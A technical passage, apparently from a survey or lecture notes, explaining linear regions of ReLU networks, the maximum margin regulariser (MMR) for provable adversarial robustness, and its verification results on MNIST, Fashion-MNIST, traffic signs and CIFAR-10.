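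The false alarm rate still depends heavily on the classifier's own margins. At an L2 radius of 0.5, one of the detectors refused 93.6% of clean images on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network. After the same network was adversarially trained, the detector refused 32.2% and still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

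## Linear regions and the maximum margin regulariser (MMR)

The first-order estimate of the margin can be wrong because the gradient may change between the input and the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within a region around the input and jumps at the region's edge, so the linear approximation is exact inside the region. The distance to the edge has a closed form. Croce and colleagues combine this distance with the first-order estimate to obtain a guaranteed margin, and MMR is a training penalty designed to enlarge both.

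### One affine function per activation pattern

A ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers takes the input $h^{(0)} = x$. Hidden layer $l$ computes the pre-activations $z^{(l)} = W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}$ and outputs $h^{(l)} = \max(0, z^{(l)})$. The last layer has no ReLU, so its pre-activations $z^{(L+1)}$ are the logits. A hidden unit is on if its pre-activation is positive and off if it is negative. The activation pattern of $x$ is the list of these states for all hidden units.

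Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU simply multiplies its input by 1 or by 0. Let $\Sigma^{(l)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then $h^{(l)} = \Sigma^{(l)} z^{(l)}$, and substituting layer by layer gives

$$z^{(l)} = V^{(l)} x + a^{(l)}, \qquad V^{(l)} = W^{(l)} \Sigma^{(l-1)} V^{(l-1)}, \qquad a^{(l)} = W^{(l)} \Sigma^{(l-1)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)},$$

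starting from $V^{(1)} = W^{(1)}$ and $a^{(1)} = b^{(1)}$. Every pre-activation, and so every logit, is an affine function of the input. The row $V_j^{(l)}$ is the input gradient of unit $j$ in layer $l$, and $V^{(L+1)}$ is the network's Jacobian.

The same formulas hold for any other input $u$ with the same pattern. Let $s_j^{(l)}$ be $+1$ if the unit is on at $x$ and $-1$ if it is off. The unit keeps its state as long as $s_j^{(l)}\left(\langle V_j^{(l)}, u \rangle + a_j^{(l)}\right) \ge 0$, which describes a half-space. The linear region of $x$ is the intersection of these half-spaces over all hidden units:

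$$Q(x) = \bigcap_{l=1}^{L} \bigcap_{j} \left\{ u : s_j^{(l)} \left( \langle V_j^{(l)}, u \rangle + a_j^{(l)} \right) \ge 0 \right\}.$$

This is immediate for the first layer. If $u$ satisfies the first layer's inequalities, it has the same first-layer activation pattern as $x$, so the second layer's pre-activations at $u$ follow the same affine formula as at $x$. The same argument applies to each subsequent layer up to the last hidden layer. Since $Q(x)$ is an intersection of half-spaces, it is a convex polytope, possibly unbounded.

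A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how this works. Let its logit margin be

$$m(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2) - 1.$$

The lines $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0$ divide the plane into four regions. Where both coordinates are positive, the logit margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Where only $x_1$ is positive, it is $x_1 - 1$, and where neither is positive it is the constant $-1$.

The boundaries bend in deeper layers. For example, a second-layer unit with pre-activation $\mathrm{relu}(x_1) + \mathrm{relu}(x_2) - 4$ switches along the line $x_1 + x_2 = 4$ where both coordinates are positive, but along $x_1 = 4$ where $x_2$ is negative. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, note that such a "bent hyperplane" can even intersect itself or split into separate pieces. The half-space description still holds because it only requires each piece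 to be flat within a single region, which it is.

Many of the half-spaces may be redundant. Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights of a fully connected network with $d$ inputs, a region has at most $2d$ faces on average, whatever the width and depth. On MNIST, with 784 pixels, the average is therefore at most 1,568, so in a network with many more hidden units than that, most of the inequalities do not form faces of a typical region. In their experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more faces than the others.

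$Q(x)$ is the region with a constant activation pattern, and the network may remain the same affine function beyond it, as *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) also points out. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) treats the two kinds of region as identical for all weights outside a set of measure zero. There is an exception when every unit in a later layer is off, because the logits are then constant whatever the earlier units do. The difference is harmless for a robustness guarantee, since using the smaller region can only make the guarantee more conservative.

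### The two distances and the guarantee

The distance from $x$ to the edge of its linear region, in the chosen $p$-norm, is

$$d_B(x) = \min_{l \le L,\; j} \frac{\left| \langle V_j^{(l)}, x \rangle + a_j^{(l)} \right|}{\| V_j^{(l)} \|_q}.$$

Each fraction is the distance from $x$ to one hyperplane, by the formula for linear classifiers. Any point closer to $x$ than the nearest hyperplane satisfies all the inequalities, so it lies inside $Q(x)$. The point on that hyperplane closest to $x$ violates none of the other inequalities, because the other hyperplanes are at least as far away, so it lies on the edge of $Q(x)$. Redundant hyperplanes therefore cannot make $d_B$ too small.

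The distance to the decision boundary of the local affine classifier is

$$d_D(x) = \min_{s \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_s(x)}{\| V_y^{(L+1)} - V_s^{(L+1)} \|_q}.$$

This would be the exact margin if the network were the same affine function everywhere. Croce and colleagues prove that, for a correctly classified input:

- if $d_D(x) \le d_B(x)$, then $d_D(x)$ is the exact input margin;
- if $d_D(x) > d_B(x)$, then the input margin is at least $d_B(x)$.

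To prove the exact case, let $u$ be the closest point to $x$ on the nearest decision hyperplane. Its distance from $x$ is $d_D \le d_B$, so it lies in $Q(x)$, where the network and the affine function agree. Two of the network's logits are therefore tied at $u$, so the margin is at most $d_D$. Any point closer than $d_D$ also lies in $Q(x)$, and the affine classifier assigns it to the true class, so the margin is at least $d_D$.

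In the other case, every point within $d_B$ of $x$ lies in $Q(x)$ and is closer to $x$ than any decision hyperplane of the affine classifier, so the network classifies all of these points correctly. This proves the lower bound. The theorem guarantees nothing beyond $d_B$, since the next region may have a completely different gradient.

The two-unit network gives these values in L2:

| Input | $d_B$ | $d_D$ | Guarantee from the theorem | True margin |
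| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.2, 1.1) | 1.1 | 0.92 | exactly 0.92 | 0.92 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | at least 1 | 1.41 |
| (3, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.77 | at least 0.5 | 2.06 |

At (1.2, 1.1), the logit margin is 1.3 and its gradient is $(1, 1)$, so $d_D = 1.3/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.92$. The nearest axis is 1.1 away, and the shortest successful perturbation ends at (0.55, 0.45), inside the same linear region. At (2, 1), $d_D = 2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, but the second unit can switch off after a distance of 1, so the theorem guarantees only 1, although $d_D$ is still the true margin. At (3, 0.5), $d_D$ is not the true margin, because the closest point on the decision hyperplane is (1.75, −0.75), where the second unit is off and the actual logit margin is still 0.75.

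The gap between the guaranteed margin and the true margin also depends on the norm. In L-infinity, the dual norm of $(1, 1)$ is 2, so at (2, 1) both $d_D$ and $d_B$ equal 1 and the margin is exactly 1. In L1, $d_D$ is 2 and $d_B$ is still 1, so the theorem again guarantees only half of the true margin.

Keeping the pixels of an image between 0 and 1 can only increase the distance to a hyperplane, but the constrained distance has no closed form, so Croce and colleagues compute it by solving a one-dimensional convex problem. They sort the hyperplanes by unconstrained distance, solve the constrained problem for each in that order, and stop once the smallest constrained distance found so far is below the next hyperplane's unconstrained distance. They usually need to solve only a small fraction of the problems. The constraint improves the lower bounds by 20% on average.

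### Looking into neighbouring regions

When the theorem gives only a lower bound, searching nearby regions can improve it. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that, for almost all weights, crossing a face between two regions changes the state of exactly one ReLU. Croce and colleagues therefore describe the next region by changing one entry of $\Sigma$ and recomputing the hyperplanes. They keep a lower bound, the distance to the nearest unexplored hyperplane, and an upper bound, the distance to the closest point found on the true decision boundary. The upper bound is the exact margin if it falls below the lower bound.

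At (2, 1), the upper bound is 1.41, because the boundary point (1, 0) lies on the edge of the region, and the lower bound is 1. Across the line $x_2 = 0$, the logit margin is $x_1 - 1$. The nearest boundary point there is again (1, 0), and the next hyperplane, $x_1 = 0$, is at distance 2. Since 1.41 is less than 2, the margin is exactly 1.41.

In a large network, there are soon too many relevant regions to check them all, so Croce and colleagues stop after five neighbouring regions. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* also works with many regions and fits a ball inside their union.

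### The regulariser

The theorem guarantees very little for an ordinary network, because the linear regions are tiny. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, measured the distance from random inputs to the nearest region boundary in fully connected MNIST networks. Throughout training, this distance stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. With 1,024 neurons, it would be about 0.0004 to 0.0015.

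In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) studied a four-layer MNIST network and found that each of the 10,000 test digits lay in a different linear region, at a median L2 distance of about 0.0006 from the region's boundary. Croce and colleagues test their MNIST networks at an L2 radius of 0.3, which is hundreds of times larger. Ordinary training does not close this gap, so the training objective has to enlarge the regions.

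For a training example, MMR adds a penalty for each distance that falls below a threshold. For a distance $d$ and a threshold $\gamma$, the penalty is the hinge

$$\phi_\gamma(d) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{\gamma}\right),$$

which falls from 1 at $d = 0$ to 0 at $d = \gamma$ and stays at 0 beyond that. MMR is the sum of a region term and a decision term:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(x) = \phi_{\gamma_B}\left(d_B(x)\right) + \phi_{\gamma_D}\left(d_D(x)\right).$$

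The user sets the two positive thresholds $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$. At (2, 1) with both thresholds at 1.5, the region term is $1 - 1/1.5 \approx 0.333$ and the decision term is $1 - 1.414/1.5 \approx 0.057$, so the penalty is about 0.39. Each term is zero once its distance reaches 1.5, and the example stops affecting the penalty when both terms are zero.

The numerator of $d_D$ uses the true class and keeps its sign, so $d_D$ is negative for a misclassified example. Without the sign, training would push the boundary away from misclassified examples too, leaving them further on the wrong side. At (0.4, 0.4) the logit margin is −0.2, so $d_D \approx -0.14$ and the decision term is about 1.09. Lowering this term moves the boundary towards the example and then past it. The region distance $d_B$ needs no sign because neither state of a hidden unit is right or wrong. Its gradient pushes each hyperplane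 away from the example, whichever side the example is on.

A small enough penalty also certifies a margin. If both thresholds equal $\gamma$ and $\mathrm{MMR}(x) \le 1 - \epsilon/\gamma$, then neither term exceeds $1 - \epsilon/\gamma$, so both distances are at least $\epsilon$ and the theorem guarantees a margin of at least $\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 2\epsilon$, any penalty of 0.5 or less is enough.

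Croce and colleagues note that choosing $\gamma_D$ smaller than $\gamma_B$ puts more weight on enlarging the linear regions, so more points satisfy $d_D \le d_B$, where the theorem gives the exact margin. An exact margin can still be small. Lee and colleagues, who enlarge linear regions to make gradient-based explanations more stable, stress that a stable gradient may be large. A large region with a steep affine function offers little protection, so the decision term is also necessary.

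### Relation to Jacobian and Lipschitz penalties

The rows of $V^{(L+1)}$ are the gradients of the logits, so $d_D$ is exactly the first-order estimate from the previous section. The decision term is also almost the same as the large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues at the input layer, because

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_D}{\gamma_D}\right) = \frac{1}{\gamma_D} \max\left(0,\; \gamma_D - d_D\right).$$

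When that loss uses the maximum over competing classes, the two differ only by the constant factor $1/\gamma_D$. Croce and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and identify the region term as the difference.

A Jacobian penalty shrinks the denominator of $d_D$, whereas the decision term of MMR acts on the whole ratio. The region term enlarges the neighbourhood in which the Jacobian at $x$ is exact. The first-order estimate has no error when $d_D \le d_B$. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, Croce and Hein (2019) point out that when $d_D$ is larger, the estimate is approximate if the closest point on the decision hyperplane lies outside $Q(x)$.

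A network with one input shows what can go wrong without the region term. Let the logit margin be

$$m(x) = 2.1 - 0.1\,\mathrm{relu}(x) - 10\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 1.1).$$

At $x = 1$ the logit margin is 2 and its slope is −0.1, so $d_D = 20$. But the slope changes to −10.1 at a kink at $x = 1.1$, so the true margin is only about 0.30. With both thresholds at 0.5, the decision term is zero, and training on it alone would not increase this example's margin. The region distance is 0.1, so the region term is 0.8, and minimising it moves the kink away from the example.

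The theorem is also closely related to the local Lipschitz guarantee of Hein and Andriushchenko, which depends on the largest gradient in a ball of radius $R$. For $R = d_B$ the gradient is constant in the ball, and the guaranteed radius is $\min\{d_D, d_B\}$. A larger $R$ can guarantee a larger radius if the neighbouring gradients are no steeper. In the two-unit network no gradient has an L2 norm above $\sqrt{2}$, so $R = \sqrt{2}$ would guarantee the full margin of 1.41 at (2, 1). Their theorem assumes continuous gradients, but the argument carries over to a path through finitely many linear regions. MMR uses the bound for $R = d_B$, which can be weaker but is easy to compute in a deep network.

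The example at (2, 1) also shows the main weakness of the region term. Robustness requires only a constant decision, but MMR also rewards a constant gradient. About 85% of the penalty there comes from the region term, even though the second unit's switching does not reduce the margin. On real data, some of the training effort may therefore go into moving region boundaries that do not affect the decision.

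Independent evidence also links region size to robustness. Patel and Montúfar cite experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of linear regions near the data dropped late in training while adversarial robustness rose. Patel and Montúfar also prove that a measure of region density gives an upper bound on how much the network's output varies over the data. The experiments show a correlation in ordinary training, so they do not establish whether enlarging the regions directly is the best way to gain robustness.

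Unlike a plain Jacobian penalty, MMR does not change when the logits are rescaled, and its region term does not change when hidden units are rescaled either. If a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias double and its outgoing weights halve, the network computes the same function. The unit's pre-activation and its gradient both double, so the distance to the unit's hyperplane stays the same.

Lee and colleagues arrived at the same formula for the region distance independently, but found its minimum over all units difficult to optimise. Directly maximising the ratio can also send it to infinity as the gradient in the denominator approaches zero. MMR avoids this because its hinge stops at the threshold. They instead separated the two parts of the ratio and used the penalty

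$$\| \nabla z_j \|_2^2 + C \max\left(0,\; 1 - |z_j|\right)$$

for each hidden unit, where $C$ sets the balance. This amounts to a Jacobian penalty on the hidden units, with a hinge that keeps their pre-activations from shrinking to zero, much as a support vector machine fixes the scale of its weights. In their MNIST network it raised the median L2 region distance from 0.0006 to 0.0092 at the same 98% accuracy, and to 0.030 at 97%.

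### Several hyperplanes at once

The minimum in $d_B$ depends on a single hyperplane, so an update of plain MMR moves only one region boundary per example, while hundreds of others may lie almost as close. For training, Croce and colleagues therefore use a version that averages the same hinge $\phi$ over the nearest hyperplanes:

$$\mathrm{kMMR}(x) = \frac{1}{k_B} \sum_{i \le k_B} \phi_{\gamma_B}\left(d_B^{\,i}(x)\right) + \frac{1}{k_D} \sum_{i \le k_D} \phi_{\gamma_D}\left(d_D^{\,i}(x)\right).$$

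Here $d_B^{\,i}$ is the distance to the $i$-th closest hyperplane of the region, and $d_D^{\,i}$ is the corresponding signed distance for the decision hyperplanes.

Moving more hyperplanes per update makes training faster. It also helps with lower bounds that use more than one region, since these depend on more than the closest hyperplane. Many other verification methods work well only if most units keep their state when the input changes slightly. A unit keeps its state if its hyperplane is far away, so the penalty also makes the network easier to check with these methods.

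Averaging weakens the link between the penalty and the guarantee. At (2, 1) with $k_B = 2$, the distances to the two axes are 1 and 2, so the region term falls from 0.333 to 0.167 although the guaranteed margin is unchanged. In a larger network with $k_B = 20$, if one hyperplane passes almost through the example and the other 19 are beyond the threshold, the region term is only about 0.05 but the guaranteed margin is almost zero. A low kMMR value is therefore not a certificate by itself, because the guarantee depends on the smallest distance.

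### Training with MMR

The full objective adds the penalty to the cross-entropy loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \mathrm{CE}(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \, \mathrm{kMMR}(x_i) \right].$$

For each batch, a forward pass gives the activation patterns, the matrices $V^{(l)}$ and the distances. When the activation patterns are fixed, each $V^{(l)}$ is a product of weight matrices, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the numerators and denominators of the distances.

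Croce and colleagues change two settings during training to make it more stable. They lower $k_B$ linearly from 10% of all hidden units to 2%, or from about 102 hyperplanes to about 20 in their network with 1,024 hidden units, so training moves many boundaries early on and mainly the nearest ones later. They also raise $\lambda$ linearly from a tenth of its final value to the full value over the first 10 of 100 epochs, so cross-entropy has relatively more influence at the start. They set $k_D$ to the number of classes, so the decision term covers every competing class.

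They chose $\lambda$, $\gamma_B$ and $\gamma_D$ by grid search for each dataset and architecture. The best values of the two thresholds were equal, and usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius $\epsilon$ at which they tested the network. They report this as an empirical finding. A plausible explanation is that the penalty competes with cross-entropy, so many examples fall short of the thresholds, but with larger thresholds their distances can still exceed $\epsilon$. Test examples may also have smaller margins than training examples.

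The code from Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) includes two examples for an L-infinity radius of 0.1. For a convolutional network on MNIST, both thresholds are 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. For a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, both thresholds are 0.15 and $\lambda$ is 1. Both combine MMR with adversarial training by replacing half of each batch with PGD examples. The two methods complement each other because PGD searches for errors that may lie several regions away, while MMR enlarges the region around each training point.

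Computing the gradients of all the hidden units takes the most computation. Croce and colleagues describe the extra computation for $V^{(l)}$ as small compared with an ordinary forward pass. But this matrix has one column per input coordinate, so computing it on MNIST is like sending several hundred additional inputs through the network. Lee and colleagues timed a training step for their own penalty, which needs the same gradients. An ordinary step took 1.3 milliseconds. With the penalty, a step took 312 milliseconds using a separate backward pass for every unit and 27 milliseconds using a parallel forward method.

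They reduced this to 3 milliseconds by sampling three input coordinates at random. Their penalty is a sum of squared derivatives, so a random subset of coordinates gives an unbiased estimate of it. MMR divides by the norm of each unit's full gradient, so sampling coordinates would give biased distances.

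## What MMR-trained networks can be proved to withstand

Croce and colleagues tested MMR on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, using two small networks. One is fully connected, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The other is a convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters, a dense layer of 100 units and an output layer. On MNIST this CNN has 4,804 hidden units. They compared MMR with plain training, with fixed-radius adversarial training, and with a method by Wong and Kolter that trains directly on a certified bound.

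The evaluation of each network gives its clean test error and two limits on its robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either unperturbed or after some perturbation within the radius. Attacks give the lower limit and certificates give the upper limit. When the two limits are equal, they are the exact robust error on the tested images.

### Verification by mixed-integer programming

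The exact verifier in these tests is the mixed-integer programming (MIP) method of Tjeng and colleagues. It searches the ball around an image for the smallest logit margin, and the image is safe if that minimum is positive. Before the search, the method computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on every hidden unit's pre-activation $z$ over the whole ball. If both bounds have the same sign, the unit is stable: it stays on or stays off throughout the ball, and the solver can treat it as linear. If $l < 0 < u$, the unit may switch. The method then describes its output $h$ with a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

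$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$. Once every $a$ has a value, the remaining problem is a linear program in the L-infinity case. With $s$ unstable units there are up to $2^s$ combinations, so the number of unstable units largely determines how long the search takes.

Wong and Kolter's verifier in effect lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves a single linear program, and a bound on its solution that is quick to compute is enough for a certificate. However, the relaxed units can take values that no real input produces. Suppose two units receive the same pre-activation $z$, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the logit margin is $0.4 + 2h_1 - h_2$. The true margin is $0.4 + \mathrm{relu}(z)$, which is never below 0.4. But at $z = 0$ the relaxation allows $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2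 = 0.5$, which gives a margin of −0.1, so the verifier cannot certify the image even though no adversarial example exists.

In the L-infinity tests, Croce and colleagues ran both Wong and Kolter's verifier and an exact solver on the first 1,000 test images, gave the solver 120 seconds per image, and accepted a certificate from either. They calculated the lower limit from the adversarial examples found by 40-step PGD, by an attack that searches linear regions, and by the exact solver. In L2 the solver ran out of time on almost every image, so they used only Wong and Kolter's verifier, on the full test sets. Croce and Hein explain that the exact method is practical only because preliminary steps simplify the problem, and that these steps are effective only in L-infinity.

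### Robust error on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table gives the CNN's results as percentages, at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The robust error lies within the stated range.

| Training | MNIST clean error | MNIST robust error | CIFAR-10 clean error | CIFAR-10 robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.91 | 74.0–100 | 24.63 | 91.0–100 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82 | 3.0–100 | 27.04 | 52.5–88.5 |
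| Wong and Kolter | 1.26 | 4.4 | 38.91 | 46.6–48.0 |
| MMR | 1.65 | 6.0 | 34.61 | 57.5–61.0 |
| MMR and adversarial training | 1.19 | 3.6 | 35.38 | 47.9–54.2 |

On MNIST, the combination of MMR and adversarial training has an exact robust error of 3.6%, the lowest certified figure in the table. With adversarial training alone, attacks succeeded on only 3.0% of the images, but the verifiers could not certify any, so the robust error could be anywhere from 3.0% to 100%. Adding MMR clearly made the robust error possible to determine, but these results don't show whether MMR also lowered that error.

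When trained without adversarial examples, MMR has a higher certified error than Wong and Kolter's method on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adding PGD adversarial examples lowers MMR's certified error from 6.0% to 3.6% on MNIST and from 61.0% to 54.2% on CIFAR-10, so these examples account for much of its best result.

On CIFAR-10 the combined method's clean error is about 3.5 percentage points lower than that of Wong and Kolter's method, but it is less robust. In the original tests the two methods' ranges for robust error just overlapped. Croce and Hein later attacked the same networks with more methods and more restarts, which raised the lower limit for the combined method from 47.9% to 48.7%. The upper limit for Wong and Kolter's network is 48.0%, so their network is provably more robust on these 1,000 images. Plain adversarial training remains competitive with the combined method, since its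 robust error could be as low as 52.5%.

The same repeat test shows how much attack-based figures can vary. For the adversarially trained CNN on Fashion-MNIST, the attack-based lower limit was 21.5% in the first paper and 25.4% in the second.

MMR compares most favourably with Wong and Kolter's method on Fashion-MNIST. The CNN trained with both MMR and adversarial training had 14.5% clean error and at most 30.7% robust error at an L-infinity radius of 0.1, against 21.7% and 32.4% for Wong and Kolter's method. On traffic signs at a radius of 4/255, Wong and Kolter's method had the lower robust error, at 36.1–36.6% against 38.3–38.4% for MMR with adversarial training.

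In L2, Wong and Kolter's training gave lower certified errors on every dataset except traffic signs. Croce and colleagues expected this because the verifier used for the L2 tests computes the same bound that Wong and Kolter's training optimises. For the fully connected MNIST network at an L2 radius of 0.3, the certified error was 5.2% with Wong and Kolter's training, 6.4% with MMR plus adversarial training, and 16.9% with adversarial training alone. Hein and Andriushchenko's Cross-Lipschitz penalty reached 7.2%, so penalising gradients at the data points already achieved most of the gain in this case.

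### Why MMR speeds up exact verification

The region term of MMR pushes the hyperplanes of hidden units away from the images, which makes more units stable and leaves the solver with fewer binary variables. A hyperplane outside the ball guarantees a stable unit in the first layer, but only makes one more likely in deeper layers.

Croce and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST CNNs trained with both MMR thresholds set to 0.15 and several values of the penalty weight $\lambda$. On the plain network, the solver took almost 2,000 minutes for 1,000 images. With a limit of 120 seconds per image, it must have run out of time on nearly all of them. On its own, it could only show that the robust error was between 1% and 100%.

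The same job took between 35 and 79 minutes on the MMR networks, about two to five seconds per image, and the solver settled at least 99.3% of the cases. Even a light penalty brought the limits close together. Verification time and robust error fell as $\lambda$ rose to 2, but at $\lambda = 3$ the network became less robust and took longer to verify.

Xiao and colleagues had developed a training method for the same purpose, with a loss that directly rewards stable units. For the same CNN architecture on MNIST, they reported a robust error between 4.9% and 5.7%, against 3.6% for MMR with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the upper limits on robust error were almost equal (54.1% and 54.2%), but the MMR network had a lower clean error, 35.4% against 38.9% for Xiao and colleagues' network. The comparison is inexact because Xiao and colleagues evaluated the full test sets, while Croce and colleagues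 evaluated only the first 1,000 images.

The networks' weights suggest a related explanation. On MNIST, adversarial training, Wong and Kolter's method and MMR all produced sparser filters than plain training in the first convolutional layer, but only the MMR networks kept this sparsity in the second. Croce and colleagues think this matters for tight certificates and fast verification. They observed the sparsity in pictures of the filters and did not test its effect by changing it alone.

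### Training without the region term

The decision term of MMR is close to earlier large-margin losses, so the case for MMR depends largely on the region term. To test the region term, Croce and colleagues trained with the decision term alone and compared the average L2 margin on 1,000 test images, using Wong and Kolter's verifier for the lower bound and the Carlini–Wagner attack for the upper bound. They used the 1,024-unit network and another with the same number of units spread over ten hidden layers.

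| Dataset and hidden layers | Average margin, full MMR | Average margin, decision term only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 1 | 0.69–1.69 | 0.35–1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.48–1.48 | 0.20–1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.12–0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.50–0.85 | 0.31–1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.68–1.18 | 0.13–1.15 |

The region term raised the lower bound in all six cases, by a factor of 1.4 to 5.3. The gains were largest in two of the three ten-layer networks, where the decision term alone left a very wide gap between the lower and upper bounds.

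The region term improves the certificates on all three datasets, but the bounds prove that it increases the average margin only on traffic signs. There, the lower bound with the region term exceeds the upper bound without it. In the other four cases, the ranges between the bounds overlap. On Fashion-MNIST with one hidden layer, the attack needed much larger changes without the region term (1.30 against 0.85). The network trained without it may have larger margins that the verifier cannot prove, or the attack may have failed to find the shortest perturbations.

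On MNIST with one hidden layer, the clean error was 1.51% with full MMR and 0.93% with the decision term alone, so some of the difference in lower bounds may reflect a different trade-off with accuracy. On traffic signs with the same architecture, full MMR had both a lower clean error and better lower bounds.

### How often the margin is exact

The theorem behind MMR gives the exact margin when the distance to the local decision boundary is no greater than the distance to the edge of the linear region. After plain training this almost never happens. After MMR training, the share of test images with an exact L2 margin depended strongly on the dataset and architecture:

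| Dataset | 1 hidden layer | 10 hidden layers | CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs | 99.97% | 94.86% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.22% | 9.90% | 0.09% |
| MNIST | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0% |

The paper's table gives 99.97%, but its text gives 12,596 of 12,630 images, or 99.73%, for what appears to be the same network. By either figure, the method found exact margins for almost the entire test set, a problem that is intractable in general. Plain training of the same network gave exact margins for 1.12% of the images.

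MMR also gave this network larger margins, averaging 0.69 on the first 1,000 test images, compared with at most 0.66 after adversarial training and at most 0.57 after plain training. MMR also had the lowest clean error of the three, at 11.15%.

None of these results held for the CNN. On traffic signs, the average margin of the MMR-trained CNN was between 0.09 and 0.59. No image met the condition, perhaps because the CNN has several times as many hidden units as the fully connected networks, and so more hyperplanes that could be the closest to an image. On MNIST, almost all the digits were closer to a region boundary than to the local decision boundary even with one hidden layer, so depth and convolution are not the only obstacles.

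The theorem is also a weak verifier when the margin is not exact. For the MMR-trained MNIST network with one hidden layer, it guaranteed an average L2 margin of 0.22. Searching up to five neighbouring regions raised this to 0.29, but Wong and Kolter's verifier proved 0.69 for the same network. Croce and colleagues therefore used the theorem mainly to design the penalty and used other methods for most of the certification.

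### Testing the Carlini–Wagner attack against exact margins

The traffic-sign network offers a rare chance to check an attack against the truth on thousands of images. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a short L2 perturbation by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \, \max\left(0,\; m(x + \delta, y)\right),$$

where $m$ is the logit margin and $c$ sets the balance between a short change and a successful one. The attack repeats the minimisation for different values of $c$. Croce and colleagues allowed 20 steps of binary search over $c$ and 10,000 optimiser iterations, as in the original attack.

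The attack generally performed well on the 12,596 images with a known margin, but its perturbation was at least 10% too long for 2,330 of them (18.5%) and at least 20% too long for 1,145. The worst was 235% too long. When an image meets the theorem's condition, the shortest successful perturbation is a straight line to a flat boundary inside one linear region, which a gradient-based search should find easily. The attack was also slower, taking 16,327 seconds against 1,701 for the method that produced both the exact margins and the lower bounds.

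Carlini and colleagues had already found such overestimates with a different attack and norm on a much smaller network. The traffic-sign test shows that they also occur in a network with 1,024 hidden units, but it covers only that one network, which has unusually large linear regions.

### MMR-Universal: one guarantee for every norm

A certificate in one norm may give no useful guarantee in another. The MNIST CNN trained for L-infinity with Wong and Kolter's method has a robust error of 4.4% at a radius of 0.1. For the same network at an L2 radius of 0.3, the verifier could not certify any images, although attacks succeeded on only 2.8% of them. Croce and Hein aimed to train networks with guarantees for every Lp norm from L1 to L-infinity at once.

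They found that it is enough to control the two extreme norms. Take an L1 ball of radius 1 and an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around an image with 784 pixels. Neither contains the other: changing one pixel by 1 is allowed only in the L1 ball, while changing every pixel by 0.1 has an L1 norm of 78.4 and is allowed only in the L-infinity ball. If the decision is constant in both balls, it is constant in their union. The largest Lp ball that fits into the union has radius

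$$\left( \epsilon_\infty^p + \frac{(\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}} \right)^{1/p},$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_\infty$ are the two radii and $d$ is the number of pixels. For $p = 2$ this gives $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.81/783} \approx 0.105$, hardly more than the L-infinity radius itself.

An affine classifier has a much better guarantee. Its decision boundary between two classes is a hyperplane, and the points on one side of a hyperplane form a convex set. If both balls lie on the correct side, so does their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both, and the decision is constant throughout it.

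The size of the hull follows from the distance formula for hyperplanes. Put the image at the origin and write a hyperplane as $\langle v, \delta \rangle = 1$. Its L1 distance is $1/\|v\|_\infty$ and its L-infinity distance is $1/\|v\|_1$. If it cuts neither ball, no entry of $v$ can exceed $1/\epsilon_1$ in size, and the absolute entries can add up to at most $1/\epsilon_\infty$. The Lp distance is $1/\|v\|_q$, where $q$ is the dual exponent, so the closest permitted hyperplane is the one with the largest $\|v\|_q$. For $q > 1$, this norm is largest when the total is concentrated in as few entries as the cap allows: $\lfloor \epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty \rfloor$ entries of size $1/\epsilon_1$ and one entry with the remainder. The largest Lp ball inside the hull therefore has radius

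$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\left( \epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q \right)^{1/q}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\epsilon_\infty} - \left\lfloor \frac{\epsilon_1}{\epsilon_\infty} \right\rfloor.$$

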